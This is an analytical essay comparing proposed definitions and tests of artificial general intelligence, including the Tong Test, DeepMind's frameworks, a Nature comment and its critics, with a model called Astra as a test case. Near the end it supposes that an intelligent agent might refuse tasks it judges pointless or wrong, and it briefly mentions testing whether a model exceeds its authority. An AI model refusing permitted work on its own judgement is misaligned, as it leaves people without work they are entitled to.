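The researchers propose to test each faculty with tasks that developers have not seen and that an independent organisation has checked. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. A system's score for a faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms.

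Burnell and colleagues present the ten scores as a profile. They would expect a system that outperforms 95% of people in nine faculties but only 5% in social cognition to fail at some things that most people can do, even though its average would be 86. They call this a hypothesis and say that researchers still have to show how each faculty affects real-world performance. They also found too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody can yet draw a complete profile of any system.

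Burnell and colleagues classify agreement with human values as a "propensity", meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. They think testers should measure propensities before a system is released, but leave them out of the ten faculties. The survey *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats alignment as a constraint on a capable system, though it counts connections to the physical world among AGI's components. The Tong Test also scores abilities and values separately, but Peng and colleagues include both in their definition.

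It is less obvious where the other criteria fit in DeepMind's second framework. Causal knowledge comes under common-sense knowledge, which is part of memory, and control of a body comes under generation, along with writing and speaking. A system with no body might therefore do well or badly on generation, depending on how testers combined the scores for its parts. The framework does not include initiative, and *The Autonomous Agency Scale* points out that a system could have all ten faculties and never use them of its own accord.

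### The claim that current systems already qualify

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California, San Diego. They concluded that AI systems with general intelligence already existed. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their argument, along with replies from philosophers.

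Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can still recognise clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to apply the same standard to machines.

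Chen and colleagues deny that an AGI needs goals of its own. They grant that language models mostly act only when a user asks them to, and compare such a model to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but speaks only when consulted. They also deny that an AGI needs a body, since we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's disability did not make him less intelligent. They think a brain in a vat would obviously be intelligent too. Ma and colleagues used the same example to argue that GPT-4's words don't refer to anything. Both could be right, since a mind might reason well even if its words lack that connection to the world.

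Will Conner, a reader who said he was no expert, replied that these examples show intelligence but not necessarily general intelligence, which might require a system to form new goals in new situations and adapt to what happens. He also noted that Hawking had a body and chose his own projects. The point about Hawking's body is fair, because he had years of ordinary physical experience before his illness. Conner's reply is weak against the oracle example, because the oracle could tell anyone who asked which goals a new situation called for.

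Daniel Story, another reader, noticed that Chen and colleagues call it biased towards humans to demand physical skill, yet define AGI by what humans can do. They could reply that moving the body is not a cognitive task, but that depends on where one draws the boundary of cognition, and the 16 broad cognitive abilities from which Hendrycks and colleagues started include control of movement. Chen and colleagues have a better defence in the word "almost" in their definition, since a system could lack a few human abilities and still meet it.

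The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected judging intelligence by behaviour alone, because correct output does not guarantee intelligence. A machine that looked up its replies in a table covering every possible typed conversation would pass any test conducted by keyboard, but it would have no intelligence. In principle the same objection applies to the Tong Test, since a table could also store movements for every possible sequence of camera images. In practice, the table of conversations alone would be larger than the visible universe. Any real system is far too small to store an answer to everything, so success on enough unfamiliar problems is good evidence that it is not just looking up answers.

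In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies *Nature* later published, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how a human mind produces its behaviour, but engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text. He thinks this known mechanism explains what the models do without reference to understanding, so establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain.

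A mechanical explanation of a system's behavior does not show that the system lacks intelligence. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of nerve cells. We also cannot tell what a model learned just from knowing that it learned by predicting text. A model that predicts the next line of a correct proof may have to work out the proof.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of the other reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant robust competence in many environments, reliable performance in new situations and autonomous pursuit of goals. They find that language models lack lasting goals and depend on people to formulate their tasks and correct their mistakes.

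They support their distrust of behaviour with an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. This shows that agreement in final answers can hide important differences. However, the researchers found this difference by observing behaviour, so the experiment is as much a reason to design better behavioural tests as to look inside the models.

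Their appeal to history also only partly succeeds. As Burnell and colleagues recount, Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. That definition doesn't mention goals. The definition in the 2007 book that popularized the term did include "autonomous self-control", along with the ability to learn to solve unforeseen problems. Early writers disagreed about autonomy, as researchers do now, so the term's original meaning can't settle whether general intelligence requires it.

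### Ten tasks and an artificial scientist

Gary Marcus, who co-wrote that reply, has also taken a much more practical approach. He and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The AGI Society notes that Marcus cited these criteria in September 2026 when he answered Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived.

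No single task on the list is necessary, because a system can fail any two and still pass. In total, 56 different combinations of successes pass. The list also has no separate requirement for values or initiative. This doesn't contradict Marcus's reply in *Nature*, where he demands autonomous goals, because he and Brundage offered the list as evidence of generality, not as a definition.

An earlier list, published by Marcus in 2022, had five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without errors, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues thought that failing some of these might show that a system was not an AGI, but doubted that passing them all would show that it was. They also noted that the cooking task needs a robot. The other four do not, so a system without a body could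 have passed under a rule that allowed one failure.

Other researchers do include initiative in their definitions. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, distinguishes general systems from merely adaptive ones by their ability to form their own goals. Michael Timothy Bennett has described AGI as an "artificial scientist". An independent scientist chooses questions as well as answering them, and designs experiments to find out what causes what. A machine that did this would meet two of the Tong Test's criteria, self-set tasks and causal understanding. It might not need a body to do mathematics, but it would need at least some control of instruments to do chemistry.

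### The definitions compared

In the following table, "in part" means that a definition requires a weaker version of the criterion or tests it only through other tasks. "Optional" means that the definition treats the criterion as a bonus or leaves it to be measured separately. "Excluded" means that the criterion doesn't affect whether a system counts as generally intelligent.

| Account | Unlimited tasks | Self-set tasks | Value alignment | Causal understanding | Embodiment |
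|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong Test | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Levels of AGI | In part | Optional | Excluded | In part | Optional |
| Hendrycks's ten abilities | In part | Excluded | Excluded | In part | Excluded |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | In part | Excluded | Optional | Required | In part |
| *Nature* comment | In part | Excluded | Excluded | In part | Excluded |
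| Reply to the comment | Required | Required | Excluded | In part | Excluded |
| Marcus–Brundage list | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | In part | Excluded |

Only the Tong Test makes value alignment a condition of AGI or strictly requires a body. Under nearly every definition, an AGI should be able to cope with tasks that nobody prepared it for, and none gives a reason to think it could do so without understanding causes. This agreement is some evidence that these two criteria are necessary, but it is weaker than the number of definitions suggests, because the definitions influenced one another, and Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both of DeepMind's frameworks.

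Meeting all five criteria would not be enough for AGI. A guide dog meets them all in a loose sense. It finds its way through changing streets, explores without being told to, is gentle with children, has learned that pushing a door opens it, and has a body. But it lacks language and abstract reasoning, and it is not competent across the range of tasks people handle. The criteria don't specify how well an agent must perform. The Tong Test's levels of difficulty could distinguish a dog from an adult, but the criteria alone could not. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring performance as well as generality.

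The five criteria also overlap. An agent that sets its own tasks must have preferences of some kind, so the self-set tasks criterion already includes half of the values criterion. The theorem by Richens and Everitt suggests that an agent able to cope with nearly any change must have causal knowledge. The Tong Test defines its tasks as changes to a simulated world, so an agent can't attempt any of them without something that serves as a body.

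The remaining criteria cover roughly three separate things: competence, motivation and a body. Examples from earlier in the debate show that it is possible to have some of these without the others. The oracle has competence without motivation, and a burglar has both but lacks the values Peng and colleagues want. A person with locked-in syndrome can have competence and motivation with very little control of the body. A test could measure all three, but anyone who combines them in one definition of intelligence has to explain why they belong together.

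### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

In September 2026, the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with tests that go back many decades. One is Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, which would measure progress by the share of ordinary human jobs a machine can do acceptably. The society also included the coffee test, the anytime intelligence test by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, and the ten tasks by Marcus and Brundage.

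Astra had direct results on some of these tests. ARC Prize had tested it independently on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI had reported its scores on many other benchmarks, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer; 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions that Astra answered with the help of tools; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For Turing's Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by its design, which is very close to Vannacci's standard for AGI. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other dimensions that researchers have proposed.

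The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. A few days after the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an unsolved question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. If the proof is correct, it is impressive evidence of what OpenAI can build, but only weak evidence that Astra is general, because a different model produced it. The proof also doesn't show that either model could act as an artificial scientist, because mathematicians had already posed the problem.

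The society found no generally accepted test for AGI. AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for it because general intelligence is general.

Whether Astra is an AGI depends heavily on the definition. Chen and colleagues thought that weaker models already qualified in February, so Astra also meets their standard. Their critics also require lasting goals and reliable performance outside tests, so Astra's scores are not enough for them unless they show both.

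The Levels of AGI give no clear answer for Astra, because its published scores are not percentiles. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 would count as competent performance if the median skilled adult completed 65% of the tasks, but not if that adult completed 90%. Giving Astra a level would require such figures for most kinds of cognitive task. DeepMind's newer framework needs similar human comparisons for each of its ten faculties.

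Under the Tong Test, the evidence is strongest for causal understanding and handling new tasks, since Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. It has also controlled simulated robots, with mixed success. The evidence about values comes largely from OpenAI, which sells the model. OpenAI called Astra the world's best-aligned model in its launch announcement and reported good results from its own test of whether the model exceeds its authority. There is hardly any evidence about self-set tasks, because in ARC-AGI-3 Astra had to discover a goal that someone else had chosen.

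### Values in the choice of a definition

People who agreed on every fact about Astra could therefore still disagree about whether it is an AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are partly about values, because every definition depends on what someone thinks is worth achieving or building.

They apply this even to definitions that are meant to be neutral. Morris and colleagues want a common language for comparing systems, assessing risks and measuring progress, but the best language for one purpose may not be the best for another. Someone mainly worried about catastrophic misuse would want to know about a system's most dangerous skill, while someone measuring scientific progress might care more about its breadth. Morris and colleagues also criticise a proposed test in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because it could encourage harmful behaviour.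 This concern is sensible, but it is about consequences, which a purely neutral definition would leave out.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find it particularly puzzling that "Levels of AGI" excludes physical tasks, since these seem no harder to measure than mental ones. They regard the choice of whether to include a body in a definition as a judgement about which tasks matter.

However, a definition can leave out the body without ranking mental work above physical work. Whether a machine needs a body to develop general intelligence is a factual question. If the definition of AGI requires a body, no system without one can be a counterexample, however capable it becomes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a similar argument about human-like thought processes, and accept it as a principled reason to leave such questions open in a definition. The argument applies equally well to bodies, but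 it doesn't settle whether an AGI should be able to do physical tasks, because that depends on which abilities "general" should cover.

They also question the assumption that intelligence is only skill at reaching goals, which underlies both Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and Legg and Hutter's measure. One could instead count the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence. An agent with this ability might refuse a task it considered pointless or wrong. This is probably the best argument for including values in the definition, but it doesn't fully support the Tong Test's criterion. Peng and colleagues want an agent's values to agree with society's, while an agent that judged goals for itself might sometimes conclude that society was mistaken.

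Most definitions treat intelligence as a property of a single person or machine. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. By that standard, the proper comparison for Astra might be a university department rather than a professor. Ideas about intelligence also change over time. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum that people once saw knowing many facts as a hallmark of intelligence, but value it less now that facts are easy to look up.

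Peng and colleagues call the Tong Test objective, and it could be in the sense that two teams testing the same agent under the same rules would get the same scores. A decathlon is objective in this way, since the judges use stopwatches and tape measures. But no measurement determines whether a decathlon should include a pole vault or a swimming race, or how many points each event should be worth, so an excellent swimmer could reasonably deny that the winner is the best all-round athlete. Similarly, a tester can measure accurately how often a robot drops a cup, but that measurement doesn't determine how much dropping cups should count against the robot's intelligence.

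Making these choices also gives an organisation some power. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the choice of benchmarks for the Levels of AGI, and any later revision, remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the levels. BIGAI similarly designs both the Tong Test and an agent meant to pass it. An independent body could run the tests, as Burnell and colleagues recommend for theirs, but the tests would still use the same definition of intelligence.

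Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the public to help make that choice. They doubt that publishing the reasons behind a definition would be enough, because outsiders often lack the expertise to propose an alternative. They cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports were open to all, but developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of the summary for policymakers. One method they mention is the citizens' assembly, in which a small group of ordinary people hears from experts and debates an issue. An assembly could reasonably decide whether a household robot should lose more points for ignoring a crying baby or for reading a teenager's messages, but whether language models understand causes is a question for researchers.
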